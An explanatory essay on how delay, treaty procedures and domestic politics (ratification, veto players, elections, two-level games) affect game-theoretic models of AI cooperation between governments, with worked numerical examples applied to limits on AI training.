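# Delay and domestic politics in models of AI cooperation between governments

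## How governments reach an agreement, and where time is lost

Governments cooperate on artificial intelligence (AI) when they act together to shape how states and companies build and use it. They might warn each other of accidents, agree on safety tests, or limit the computing power used to train a new model. Researchers who ask whether rival governments could cooperate often use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The usual model has two players, often the United States and China, and each decides whether to race ahead or hold back.

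Models of AI cooperation between governments treat each state as a single decision-maker with one set of preferences, which is known as the unitary-actor assumption. Many also leave out delay. The basic model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) has two countries choose once, at the same time, and assumes that each country's companies follow the national choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a single round, in which each state either races towards superintelligence or pauses. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes but keeps the United States and China as the two primary actors.

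Roussel and colleagues list "nested games" among the limits of their model, because a ruling party in the United States also plays to keep power through a four-year presidential cycle, and its short-term moves may contradict the country's long-term interest. Abraham and colleagues concede that real governments may not move simultaneously. These simplifications seem fair enough for the question the models mostly address, which is whether restraint could be in a state's interest at all. They are much less safe for asking whether two governments that both want restraint could get it in place in time and keep it there, because real agreements pass through negotiators, ministries, legislatures and inspectors, any of whom can delay or reject them.

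### From first contact to the answer to a violation

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sketches several futures, including one in which countries limit the size of new training runs to reduce race pressures. To agree on such a limit, officials first find out, through embassies or at a summit, whether the other side is interested. Delegations then bargain over a text, settling questions such as what counts as a training run and who may inspect a data centre. Each delegation works from instructions and has to refer any proposal outside them back to its capital.

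The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the default rules for the later stages. A treaty between two states requires both to accept the text, while a large conference can adopt a text by a two-thirds vote. Signing normally fixes the wording, but it binds a state immediately only if the negotiating states intended it to. Otherwise, the state becomes bound by ratifying the treaty, a formal act that usually follows approval at home.

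According to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, a signature of this second kind still expresses a willingness to continue the process and obliges the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A government that had just signed a limit on training runs could hardly start the largest run in history the next day. The general rule does not settle whether it could finish a run already under way.

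A treaty binds the states that have ratified it from the date it enters into force. Negotiators can specify that date or a required number of ratifications. If they specify neither, the treaty enters into force only when every negotiating state has ratified it, so the slowest state determines how long this takes. Negotiators can also agree to apply the text provisionally until then.

If one side later commits a material breach of a two-party treaty, the United Nations convention on the law of treaties entitles the other to suspend or end it. If the treaty has more parties, the others must agree unanimously to suspend it as a whole. However, a state that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator, and any party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. This last rule might well apply to an AI limit, since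 one state's secret training run could undermine the others' reasons for holding back.

### Four places where time goes

Message delay is the time between one government sending a message and the other receiving and answering it. Under the United Nations convention, for example, a notice sent through a treaty's depositary, the body that keeps the official text, counts as received only once the depositary has informed the state it was meant for. Today, transmission probably causes less of the delay than preparing a reply does. A ministry that receives an alarming message about an AI incident has to establish what happened and clear a reply with other departments. A direct line, such as the incident channel between the United States and China, can only partly shorten that process.

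Detection delay, the time between a violation and its discovery by the other side, can last years. The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in 1975 with the Soviet Union as a party, but Western governments did not learn the scale of its secret weapons programme until a defector revealed it in 1989. For AI, the delay would depend on what inspectors could see. Abraham and colleagues make the general point that punishment works only if countries can detect that a rival is not cooperating.

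Implementation delay runs from the discovery of a violation until a response is in effect. A state that wants to suspend a treaty under the United Nations convention must notify the other parties and then, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. If the accused state objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement before the suspension. Negotiators can write a quicker procedure into a treaty, and would have good reason to do so for AI. Even then, new export controls or a restarted training programme would take time to organise.

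Ratification delay is the time between signature and ratification. A conference adopted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980, a wait that combines the ratification delays of many states. Few AI rules would survive such a wait unchanged. Most proposals for AI treaties limit training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model, but better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to train an equally capable model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes one proposal for holding a treaty meeting at least once a year to review the limit, and cites other researchers who want revision as often as every couple of months. A fixed limit could be out of date before the last legislature votes on it. This is a reason for the treaty to let some body adjust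 the limit later, though legislatures may hesitate to approve a treaty without knowing what the limit will be.

### Who has to approve

In the United States, the president negotiates, and what US law calls a treaty then needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block it. The Senate can also attach conditions, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*). If senators amend the text itself, the other countries must also agree to the changes, which reopens negotiations.

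Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90 per cent of American international agreements are executive agreements, which bind the country in international law without the two-thirds Senate vote. They can rest on an ordinary act of Congress, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. The Obama administration joined the Paris Agreement on climate change by executive agreement. Courts have not settled which subjects require a treaty, so a president who signed an AI agreement could face a dispute over whether it should have been a treaty, as well as over its content. Even without a treaty vote, Congress might have to legislate if the agreement needed new domestic rules, such as a duty on companies to admit inspectors.

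In the European Union, the Commission, which is the EU's executive, usually negotiates on a mandate from the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. The Council authorises signature and later concludes the agreement, the EU's equivalent of ratification. It decides by qualified majority on most subjects and unanimously on some, including foreign and security policy. The European Parliament must consent if the agreement falls in a field where it legislates jointly with the Council, as it did for the EU's AI Act, but it cannot amend the text. If an agreement also covers powers that the member states have kept, they commonly join alongside the EU, and each ratifies under its own constitution. National security is one of those powers, so a broad treaty on advanced AI could easily require this. Many more bodies can then delay an agreement. In October 2016, for example, the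 parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region, held up the signature of the EU's trade agreement with Canada.

China's formal procedure is shorter. The State Council, the country's cabinet, oversees negotiations and can approve many agreements itself. Treaties and important agreements go to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the part of the legislature that meets between its yearly sessions, and the president ratifies those it approves. The Communist Party's leadership holds political control, and a 2023 law places all foreign relations work under the party's direction. It would be extraordinary for the Standing Committee to reject an agreement the leadership had accepted. China may still decide slowly, because ministries and party bodies can disagree before the leadership settles a position. Outsiders see little of that stage, so a foreign negotiator may be unable to tell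 whether China is moving slowly toward agreement or has decided to refuse without saying so.

These rules determine each side's win-set, meaning all the agreements that the bodies whose approval is needed at home would accept.

### Treaties and declarations

Governments can avoid most of the approval process by issuing a political declaration, which states shared aims without creating legal duties. Whether a document is binding depends on whether the parties meant to create legal rights and duties, not on its title. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, states often choose the word "declaration" to show that they do not intend to be bound, but the 1984 Joint Declaration by Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. Governments can also make some binding agreements faster, for example by exchanging notes that repeat the same text. According to the guide, they sometimes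 use this method to avoid legislative approval.

AI diplomacy has tended to produce non-binding agreements. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI at a summit in Britain on 1 November 2023. Scholefield and colleagues report a common complaint among researchers that many initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles, though the Council of Europe's 2024 convention is binding. A declaration avoids the delay of ratification, but a government that ignores it breaks no legal obligation. Mulligan says non-binding instruments in general can still carry moral and political pressure to comply. The other delays remain, because a state that relies on a rival's political promise to limit training runs still has to discover a violation and organise a response, as it would under a treaty.

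### The game in one table

In game theory a game consists of players, the choices open to them, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. The model of Abraham and colleagues concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. Each country develops it either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects safety. For illustration, let the country that gets there first receive 10 and the other 2. Equal choices give even odds. A country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival has one chance in four of being first, and any acceleration costs both countries 1 in shared risk. The expected payoffs, with Country 1's first in each cell, are then:

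| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Country 1 gains by accelerating whatever Country 2 does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if Country 2 holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if Country 2 accelerates. Country 2 faces the same payoffs, so both accelerate and get 5 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium, a combination of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone, is for both to accelerate.

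If the shared cost rises from 1 to 3, every payoff outside the top-left cell falls by 2. Accelerating against a country that holds back now yields 5, less than the 6 from joint restraint, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration remains one too, because it gives each country 3, while a country that holds back alone gets 1. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game. With these numbers, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium when the shared cost reaches 2. In general, the threshold is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *A* and *B* are the payoffs for coming first and second and *x* is the chance that a country which holds back alone still wins.

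In the coordination game, a state will hold back if it expects the other to do so, so slow messages and long ratifications are harmful because they leave it unsure whether the other will cooperate. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also requires a penalty for cheating, so the time it takes to detect cheating and respond matters most.

A penalty requires a future. If the two states play the prisoner's dilemma over and over, each can threaten to accelerate for good once it catches the other cheating. How much the threat weighs depends on discounting, the practice of counting later payoffs for less than present ones. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, a payoff one period away counts δ times its size, and a payoff two periods away δ² times. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, proved the exact condition under which this threat sustains cooperation when detection is uncertain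 but there are no false alarms:

(1 − δ)*G* ≤ δψ*v*

*G* is the one-period gain from cheating, *v* is the loss per period once cooperation has collapsed, and ψ is the chance that a violation raises an alarm in the period it happens. In the table, *G* and *v* equal 1. If a violation always raises an alarm, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to keep both countries at the baseline. They need about 0.67 if the chance of an alarm is one in two, and about 0.91 if it is one in ten.

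AGI complicates the threat of punishment because its arrival ends the game. In the repeated version by Abraham and colleagues, each round has probability *p* of passing without AGI, and *p* works much like a discount factor. When *p* is low, a government has little reason to fear a punishment that starts next round.

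## How the need for approval at home limits what can be agreed

A prisoner's dilemma gives each country one set of payoffs, but real governments often disagree internally about what they want from a negotiation. The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) that these divisions help determine which agreements are possible. He started from the 1978 Bonn economic summit, where West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1 per cent of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth, and the United States promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices by the end of 1980.

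In each capital, a faction already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but could not get it through alone. Officials in the German chancellor's office favoured a stimulus, which the finance ministry and the central bank opposed. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt pretended in public to be reluctant and "let himself be pushed". American negotiators occasionally asked their foreign counterparts to press them harder on oil imports. Putnam concluded that the policy changes needed foreign pressure, and that the pressure would have failed without allies at home. Because German officials disagreed, a payoff table cannot capture what Germany wanted in 1978 in the single figure it requires.

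Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which each leader plays at two tables at once. At the international table, negotiators work out a tentative text. At the domestic table, the people whose consent the leader needs accept or reject it. Putnam calls any such consent "ratification", so the term covers a trade union's cooperation with an austerity programme as well as the legal act that binds a state to a treaty.

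The people who must approve an agreement at home compare it only with the reversion point, which is what happens if the talks produce no agreement. A senator who thinks a proposed AI limit is badly designed may still vote for it if the alternative is no limit.

Any agreement has to lie inside both sides' win-sets, the sets of deals that each side could get approved at home. Large win-sets are more likely to overlap, but a negotiator with a large win-set is also easier to press for concessions, because the other side knows that worse terms would still be approved.

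### What makes a win-set larger or smaller

The less a group loses when talks fail, the fewer agreements it will accept. Putnam therefore expected self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements and to drive harder bargains in those they make. A two-thirds voting requirement almost certainly leaves fewer possible agreements that can win approval at home than a simple majority does, while strong party discipline increases the number. Publicity often reduces it by rousing groups that worry less about failure, which is one reason diplomats like secrecy.

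Negotiators can also offer benefits in exchange for support. Jimmy Carter's White House offered public works projects, among other inducements, to win over wavering senators on the Panama Canal treaty. In Putnam's account, the value of a concession depends on the votes it changes, not on its worth to the country as a whole. Relaxing chip export controls, even if worth billions, would do little to get an AI treaty approved if the gains went to people who already supported it.

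Disagreement at home can make a deal easier to reach. Suppose 45 per cent of voters would accept agreement X but prefer no agreement to agreement Y, another 45 per cent would accept Y but not X, and the last 10 per cent would accept either. Each agreement would then pass with 55 per cent of the vote. If 90 per cent held the first view, only X could pass, so a nearly united country would have a smaller win-set than the divided one.

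This works only where people disagree about the content of a deal. Where they want much the same thing but disagree about how much risk of deadlock to accept, as Putnam thought was true of nuclear arms talks, division mainly makes approval less certain. An AI limit would probably face both kinds of disagreement, since some opponents would find it too strict and others too weak.

### Breaking a promise and failing to deliver it

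A government defects voluntarily when it could keep its promise but chooses not to. Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a government cannot keep its promise because it fails to win approval at home. For example, in the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a way of valuing certain imports for tariffs, but Congress refused.

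At Bonn, negotiators worried much more about whether Carter could keep his commitments than about whether he would choose to break them. Germany and Japan irreversibly carried out their parts of the deal more than six months before Carter acted on oil prices, and nearly two years before his decision took effect. The United States could have kept the gains and broken its promise, but it did not. Putnam attributes this to the political and diplomatic damage that reneging would have caused.

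Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma depends on the threat of retaliation. A threat to accelerate AI development permanently may deter a government from cheating, but it does not help a willing government get the votes it needs in its legislature. The other side may also struggle to tell whether a government cheated or failed to win approval, especially since a government that has changed its mind can blame its legislature. The other side may then punish a willing partner or excuse one that cheated.

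### A limit between 0 and 100

Suppose two states negotiate a limit on AI development, on a scale from 0 (no limit) to 100 (the strictest). If they fail to agree, the limit stays at 0. State B's government wants 70 and makes a single offer. State A's government wants 30. Each player accepts any limit that is at least as close to its ideal as 0 is.

At 0, A's government is 30 points from its ideal, so it will accept anything up to 60. B would like 70 and offers 60. Now suppose that A's legislature must also approve. The outcome depends on what the legislature wants:

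| A's legislature wants | Highest limit it accepts | Result | Distance from A's government's ideal | Distance from B's ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no vote needed) | – | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 15 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | no deal | 30 | 70 |

A's government does better with a legislature that wants 20 than with no legislature, because B has to offer 40 instead of 60. If the legislature wants 15, the government gets exactly what it wants. If the legislature wants less than 15, the most it will accept is below the government's ideal, and if it wants 0, no deal is possible.

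The idea that a negotiator gains from needing approval at home is known as the Schelling conjecture, after the economist Thomas Schelling. His *An Essay on Bargaining* distinguishes deceiving the other side about the facts from a purely tactical bluff. A legal constraint is stronger than a bluff because the other side can see it and the negotiator cannot remove it. During the Panama Canal talks, according to Putnam, the American secretary of state repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship can make this kind of claim less credibly, so American negotiators could probably use it more easily than Chinese ones in talks on AI.

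The bargain in the example is better only for A's government, and it sets a weaker AI limit. B cannot copy the tactic by pointing to a legislature that wants 90, because that legislature would accept any limit over none. When failing to agree means having no limit, the need for approval therefore tends to strengthen the bargaining position of the state that wants a weaker one. To use the tactic, B would need a legislature that rejects weak limits, perhaps because they would burden its companies without making anyone much safer. If that legislature rejected everything below 50 and A's rejected everything above 40, there would be no deal, even though both governments would have accepted 55.

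The result also depends on who makes the offer. If A's government does, it can propose 30, and B will accept. A legislature at 20 then changes nothing, but one at 10 forces the government down to 20, further from its ideal. In *Strategic Ratification*, Humphreys (2007) reports the same pattern from earlier theory, that the need for approval can help a weak bargainer and hurt a strong one.

The reversion point can also move. If an AI accident convinced A's legislature that having no agreement was 10 points worse than before, a legislature at 20 would accept limits up to 50.

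### Several bodies with a veto

In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis defined a veto player as a person or body whose consent is needed to change a policy. Policy tends to become harder to change as the number of veto players grows and as their preferences move apart. However, adding a veto player whose preferences lie between those of the existing ones makes no difference, which Tsebelis called absorption.

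Adding an upper house that wants 25 to the example leaves the limit at 40, because the lower house, which wants 20, is already the tighter constraint. Adding a regional parliament that wants 10 cuts the limit to 20, and adding one that wants 0 ends the talks. The most reluctant body sets the limit, so the number of veto players is a poor guide to what a state can accept, at least when everyone knows what each body wants.

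Federal states and the European Union add further layers of bodies that must approve an agreement. Putnam's example was farm trade talks between the United States and what was then the European Community. A change in European farm policy needed a unanimous vote of the member states' ministers, each government needed support at home for its vote, and a coalition government might first have to persuade each of its parties. König and Slapin (2004) wrote that most research on how EU states negotiate their founding treaties treated each state as a single actor, but they pointed to newer work in which supranational bodies and parliaments may also influence the result.

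These layers may give the EU leverage. Clark, Duchesne and Meunier argue that the EU often succeeds in trade talks with the United States because its institutions give its negotiators bargaining power. If so, the EU could not count on the same advantage if it wanted stricter AI limits than its partner, for the same reason that B could not.

### When the constraint helps, and when the talks fail

The table suggests a limit to Schelling's conjecture, and Milner and Rosendorff (1997), in *Democratic Politics and International Trade Negotiations*, derived a similar one for trade. They found that, with no election in prospect, the conjecture holds only when the legislature is not too hawkish (hostile to concessions). In the AI example, a hawkish legislature is one close to 0. With more layers, some body with a veto is more likely to be that reluctant.

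The model's result changes when there is an election, because the executive can no longer be sure what the legislature will accept. Under this uncertainty, as divisions in government grow, approval becomes more likely to fail and the executive loses influence over the foreign country. A federal state whose regions vote on different dates may face this uncertainty for much of a negotiation.

The AI example shows how uncertainty can prevent a deal that everyone would accept. Suppose B thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that A's legislature wants 20 and a 20 per cent chance that it wants 15. An offer of 30 would pass either way and bring B 30 points closer to its ideal than no deal would. An offer of 40 would bring B 40 points closer, but it would pass only if the legislature wants 20, so B's expected gain is 0.8 × 40 = 32. Since this is more than the certain gain of 30, B offers 40 and accepts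 a 20 per cent chance that the talks fail.

A's government cannot solve this by telling B that the legislature wants 15. It would make the same claim to get a limit of 30 even if the legislature wanted 20, so B has no reason to believe it.

Whether the failure happens at the negotiating table or in the legislature depends on what A's government knows. *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (Iida 1993) turned Putnam's account into a formal model and separated the foreign side's uncertainty about the domestic constraint from that of the negotiator's own government. If only the foreign side is unsure, the constraint may or may not improve the negotiator's bargain, but it does not make approval hard to win. In the example, if A's government knew that the legislature would reject 40, it would refuse that offer at the table.

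If neither side knows the position of a government's legislature, that government may sign an agreement that the legislature then rejects. Iida found that a negotiator who needs approval can still do better on average than one who does not. A national government usually knows its own party better than it knows a dozen regional parliaments, so extra layers of approval probably increase the uncertainty that leads to failed votes.

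A government that faces this risk may wonder whether to ask for approval at all. An American president has some choice, because many agreements can go ahead without a Senate vote. Mo (1995), in *Domestic Institutions and International Bargaining*, asked when negotiators would willingly give a domestic agent a veto. Mo concludes that when the foreign country is unsure what the negotiators want, they refuse a veto only to agents whose preferences are too far from their own, so giving one to a moderately reluctant body can make sense. Where a constitution gives regions or member states a veto, the negotiator must accept it whether or not it helps.

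Most of these models place a domestic constraint on only one side. In *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, Tarar (2001) places one on both. When each negotiator knows the other's constraint, one with a high constraint gets a better deal against one with a low or medium constraint than if neither were constrained. When they do not know, the reverse can happen, and in one equilibrium delayed agreement leaves both worse off than if neither were constrained. A regional veto that raised one side's constraint from medium to high could therefore improve that side's terms, or delay agreement and leave both sides worse off, depending on how well the other side understood the constraint.

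Whether a domestic constraint helps a negotiator also depends on who elects the negotiator. Tarar (2005), in *Constituencies and Preferences in International Bargaining*, found that a nationally elected president benefits from a constraint. It can hurt an executive whose voters differ from those of the approving legislators, as may happen in coalition or minority governments. Regions and member states with vetoes usually represent different voters from the negotiator's, so their vetoes may be more likely to hurt the negotiator. That fits poorly with the trade successes that Clark, Duchesne and Meunier attribute to the EU's institutions.

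### A legislature that can wait

In the 0 to 100 example, rejection ends the talks. In practice, a legislature that rejects a text often expects the negotiators to come back with another. Humphreys modelled this by letting two negotiators make alternating offers, each subject to approval by one side's ratifier. Every rejection delays agreement by a round. The ratifier prefers any deal to none, so it would have no influence if only one offer could be made, but with repeated offers it can reject a poor deal and wait for a better one.

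In one case, the negotiators divide a dollar and the ratifier receives a small part of Player 2's share. Suppose both negotiators value a dollar next round at 90 cents today. Without a ratifier, Player 1 offers Player 2 about 47 cents. If the ratifier values next round's dollar at 98 cents, the offer rises to about 83 cents under Humphreys's formula, because Player 1 is in effect bargaining with the ratifier, who is more patient than Player 2. A ratifier less patient than Player 2 would not change the offer.

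A patient ratifier does not always help its own side. In another of Humphreys's examples, the players bargain over two issues, and each negotiator would accept the other's ideal outcome rather than wait. Player 2 has to change its offer to satisfy a patient ratifier, which lowers the payoffs from 9 and 10 to 8.3 and 9.7. Such losses would probably be more common with several ratifiers who could each hold out.

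The model assumes that waiting is equally harmful in every round and that the available deals do not change. Neither assumption is likely to hold for AI, where a limit that both sides would accept this year may be useless next year. A legislature that thinks it can safely wait may be wrong about how fast the technology is moving.

### How ambitious to be when approval is uncertain

Environmental treaties have given economists a reason to study uncertain approval among many countries at once. Köke and Lange (2017), in *Negotiating environmental agreements under ratification constraints*, modelled negotiators who choose how much each country must cut its pollution and how many ratifications the treaty needs before it enters into force. When they choose, they do not know the preferences of the pivotal voter in each country, the one whose vote decides the outcome. A country whose ratification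 is decisive ratifies if

*b* ≥ (*C*(*q*) − *C*(*q*₀)) / (*r*(*q* − *q*₀))

Here *b* is the value the pivotal voter puts on each unit of reduced pollution, *q* is the agreed cut, *q*₀ is the cut the country would make anyway, *C* is the cost of cutting and *r* is the required number of ratifications. The right-hand side is the country's extra cost divided by the extra cuts that all *r* countries make together. Each further cut costs more than the last, so the right-hand side rises with *q* and a more ambitious treaty is less likely to pass.

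Köke and Lange found that as uncertainty about approval at home grows, the agreed cuts first become smaller and then larger again. When there is a little uncertainty, negotiators agree to smaller cuts because a small concession greatly improves the chance of approval. As uncertainty grows further, the same concession hardly changes that chance, so negotiators return to the cuts they originally wanted.

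The AI example behaves in a similar way. Suppose the highest limit that A's legislature will accept is equally likely to lie anywhere within a certain distance of 40, and B chooses the offer with the best expected gain:

| Legislature's highest acceptable limit | B's best offer | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 40 | 40 | 100% |
| 30 to 50 | 30 | 100% |
| 25 to 55 | 27.5 | 92% |
| 20 to 60 | 30 | 75% |
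| 0 to 80 | 40 | 50% |

The offer is the same in the first and last rows, but in the last it has only an even chance of approval. An ambitious text may therefore mean that the negotiators are confident about the votes at home or that they have no idea how those votes will go.

The number of ratifications a treaty should require depends on why ratification is uncertain. Köke and Lange found that the treaty should require all the countries to ratify if the same events sway voters everywhere. Requiring fewer can be better when different events sway voters in each country, since at least one country is then likely to fail to ratify. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 ratifications, which had to include industrialised countries with at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon emissions.

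A serious AI accident would probably sway voters in many countries at once, while an election or a coalition crisis would affect only one. The extra approvals required in federal and supranational systems mostly add to the risk of local surprises. If each of the EU's 27 member states had a 99 per cent chance of approving a text, and their decisions were independent, the chance that all 27 would approve it would be about 76 per cent. A lower ratification threshold would let a broad AI treaty take effect before every country had approved it. It would not help an agreement meant to secure mutual restraint between the United States and China, because both would have to ratify.

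In their published article, Köke and Lange are more hopeful about the need for approval at home than most writers in this literature. They identify reasons to expect more countries to join the negotiations than in models that treat each country as a single actor. By raising participation, the need for approval can increase the benefits of a stable agreement.

### Why two-level games are hard to test

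The number of failed votes understates how much the need for approval matters. Putnam pointed out that negotiators who expect a rejection may abandon the talks before anyone votes, and that if they fully knew the win-sets, they would never submit a text that was bound to fail. Negotiators may also weaken a treaty beforehand so that the legislature will pass it easily, or never propose one at all.

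*In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) raises a more basic objection, that formal ratification of international agreements is rare. On this view, leaders mostly worry about the voters who can remove them from office. Putnam uses "ratification" broadly enough to accommodate this objection, but if any domestic resistance counts as a failed ratification, it is hard to say what evidence would contradict the theory.

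Researchers also can't easily measure a win-set. Negotiators have reasons to understate the size of their own, and Putnam found that those at Bonn were usually wrong about politics in the other capitals. A researcher who infers the win-set from the final agreement can explain any result after the fact.

The predictions depend heavily on decision makers' preferences. Dai (2002), in *Political Regimes and International Trade*, re-examined a model in which two democracies agree on lower trade barriers than a democracy and an autocracy do, and found that either pair could agree on the lower barriers, depending on those preferences. Kiesow Cortez, in *Domestic Institutions and the Political Economy of International Agreements*, suggests that the number of veto players affects whether governments use international agreements to make their reforms credible. A country with many veto players might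 therefore sign more agreements than one would expect from its win-set.

Some predictions are specific enough to check. Humphreys predicts that negotiators gain from disagreement in their own camp on issues that divide the two governments, and lose from it on issues where the governments agree. For example, if both governments wanted inspections of data centres but A's legislature disliked them, B could win over the legislature by weakening the inspections, which would not benefit A's government. Putnam proposed a test based on who receives concessions. Governments that bargain as single actors should care about what a concession is worth to the other country as a whole, whereas governments that also need approval at home should aim concessions at the other country's undecided legislators and interest groups.

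## Elections and industry lobbying in models of treaties

A government that signs a treaty may lose a later election, and its successor may not want the treaty. Most models of domestic approval leave this out, because they assume that a deal lasts once the people whose approval it needs have accepted it. Canada's Liberal government ratified the Kyoto Protocol and promised to cut emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level. The Conservatives took office in 2006, let emissions rise, and began Canada's withdrawal in 2011. A leader who signs a treaty has to think about who will be in office when it starts to constrain policy, and the treaty may itself affect who wins office.

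### Why a leader might sign a treaty that a successor can ignore

Democracies have negotiated hundreds of international agreements, many without effective enforcement. Battaglini and Harstad (2020), in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties*, explain this by the incumbent's wish to be re-elected.

In their model, the government of a polluting country and a foreign government first agree on a treaty that requires the polluter to cut emissions and sets a sanction if it does not. The polluting country then holds an election between a "green" party, which has a low cost of complying, and a "brown" party, which has a high one. The median voter's cost is between the two. Finally, the winner complies if doing so costs it less than the sanction.

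Suppose compliance costs the green party 2, the median voter 5 and the brown party 8. The election is otherwise even, and each point the median voter would save under one party raises that party's chance of winning by 5 percentage points.

| Sanction | Green party in office | Brown party in office | Voter's loss under green | Voter's loss under brown | Green party's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
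| 1 | takes the sanction | takes the sanction | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | complies | takes the sanction | 5 | 2 | 35% |
| 5 | complies | takes the sanction | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 8 | complies | takes the sanction | 5 | 8 | 65% |
| 9 | complies | complies | 5 | 5 | 50% |

(When the two costs are equal, the model assumes that the green party complies and the brown party does not.)

With a sanction of 9, both parties would comply, so the treaty is strong, but it wins neither party any votes because the voter gets the same policy from both. A green incumbent does best with a sanction of 8, at which the voter wants to comply but the brown party does not. A brown incumbent does best with a sanction of 2, because the voter would rather accept that sanction than have the green party comply at a cost of 5. Either incumbent can raise its chance of re-election from 50 to 65 per cent by signing a treaty that the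 brown party would break.

The foreign government accepts this because the model allows side payments. The two governments pick the sanction that maximizes their joint payoff, which includes the value the incumbent puts on staying in office. If compliance is worth 10 to the foreign country and imposing the sanction costs that country nothing, the green incumbent prefers the weak treaty when it values holding office at more than about 37, and the brown incumbent does so at more than about 17. Below its threshold, each incumbent signs the strong treaty.

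When the negotiators can also choose the size of the cut, they tend to promise too much. They expect the brown party to do less than the treaty says, so they raise the target to compensate. Negotiators may therefore write an ambitious treaty because they are confident about the votes at home, because they know little about those votes, or because they expect only one party to keep the promise. A strict limit on AI training with weak inspections would fit this last pattern.

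The Kyoto talks offer some support for the model. American negotiators aimed to hold emissions at their 1990 level until Vice President Al Gore took charge and pushed them to accept a 7 per cent cut, which the Senate was very unlikely to approve. Battaglini and Harstad read this as preparation for Gore's presidential campaign in 2000. In New Zealand, a conservative government negotiated the protocol and its Labour successor ratified it. Both cases fit the model, but they would fit equally well if left and right disagreed about climate policy and nobody had designed the treaty to win votes.

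The statistical evidence is also mixed. In a 2016 working-paper version of the article, Battaglini and Harstad used data on 151 countries and 31 environmental treaties, and found that democracies were more likely than other states to sign. They also studied carbon dioxide emissions in 143 countries from 1960 to 2011. A simple regression suggested that treaties reduced emissions more in democracies, which contradicts the theory. When they controlled for fixed differences between countries, the estimated reduction was smaller in democracies, as the theory predicts. Neither test shows that leaders weakened enforcement to be re-elected.

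Other models reach different conclusions about elections. In Spycher's *Elections and Political Polarisation* (2024), a green incumbent often has to temper its ambitions to stay in office, so the tendency to promise too much may depend on the model's setup. In *Reelection Incentives and the Sustainability of International Cooperation*, Conconi and Sahuguet study a repeated prisoner's dilemma between countries whose leaders serve limited terms, and find that full cooperation can last only if the leaders can be re-elected. A leader in a final term has less to fear from a punishment that falls on a successor. If that applies to AI, a second-term American president would be a less reliable partner in a mutual limit than a first-term one.

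### Bargaining shortly before an election

In Battaglini and Harstad's model, the new government can only comply or face the sanction. In practice, it may try to reopen the terms. Britain's Labour Party did so in 1974, a year after a Conservative government took the country into the European Economic Community, and won concessions in exchange for staying in. *Re-election and Renegotiation* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2018) examines how the prospect of renegotiation affects the original deal.

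In their model, a foreign government pays the home government to take part in a joint project. Neither of the home country's two political parties wants the project without payment, but one is friendlier to it. After an election, some event makes the project more or less attractive to the home country, and either government may propose a new payment. If the two governments cannot agree, the old payment stands, but the home government can still withdraw.

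A government that would carry on at the old payment cannot get a larger one, because nobody would believe its threat to leave. A hostile government can make that threat more often. It is therefore more likely to extract better terms from a given situation, and also more likely to end a project that voters would have liked to keep. Buisseret and Bernhardt show that a voter prefers the hostile party if

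*v* ≤ (*f* + *h*)/2 + (*F* − *s*)

Here *v* is the project's value to the voter without any payment, *f* and *h* are its values to the friendly and hostile parties, *F* is its value to the foreign government, and *s* is the payment already agreed.

Suppose state B pays state A to accept an AI limit. The limit is worth 10 to B, −2 to A's friendly party, −6 to its hostile party and −1 to its median voter. If the agreed payment is 4, the right-hand side is −4 + 6 = 2, and the voter chooses the hostile party even though the friendly party's valuation is much closer to the voter's own. If the payment is 8, the right-hand side falls to −8 + 6 = −2, and the voter chooses the friendly party. When the deal is generous, voters have less to gain from a tough negotiator and more to lose if the deal collapses.

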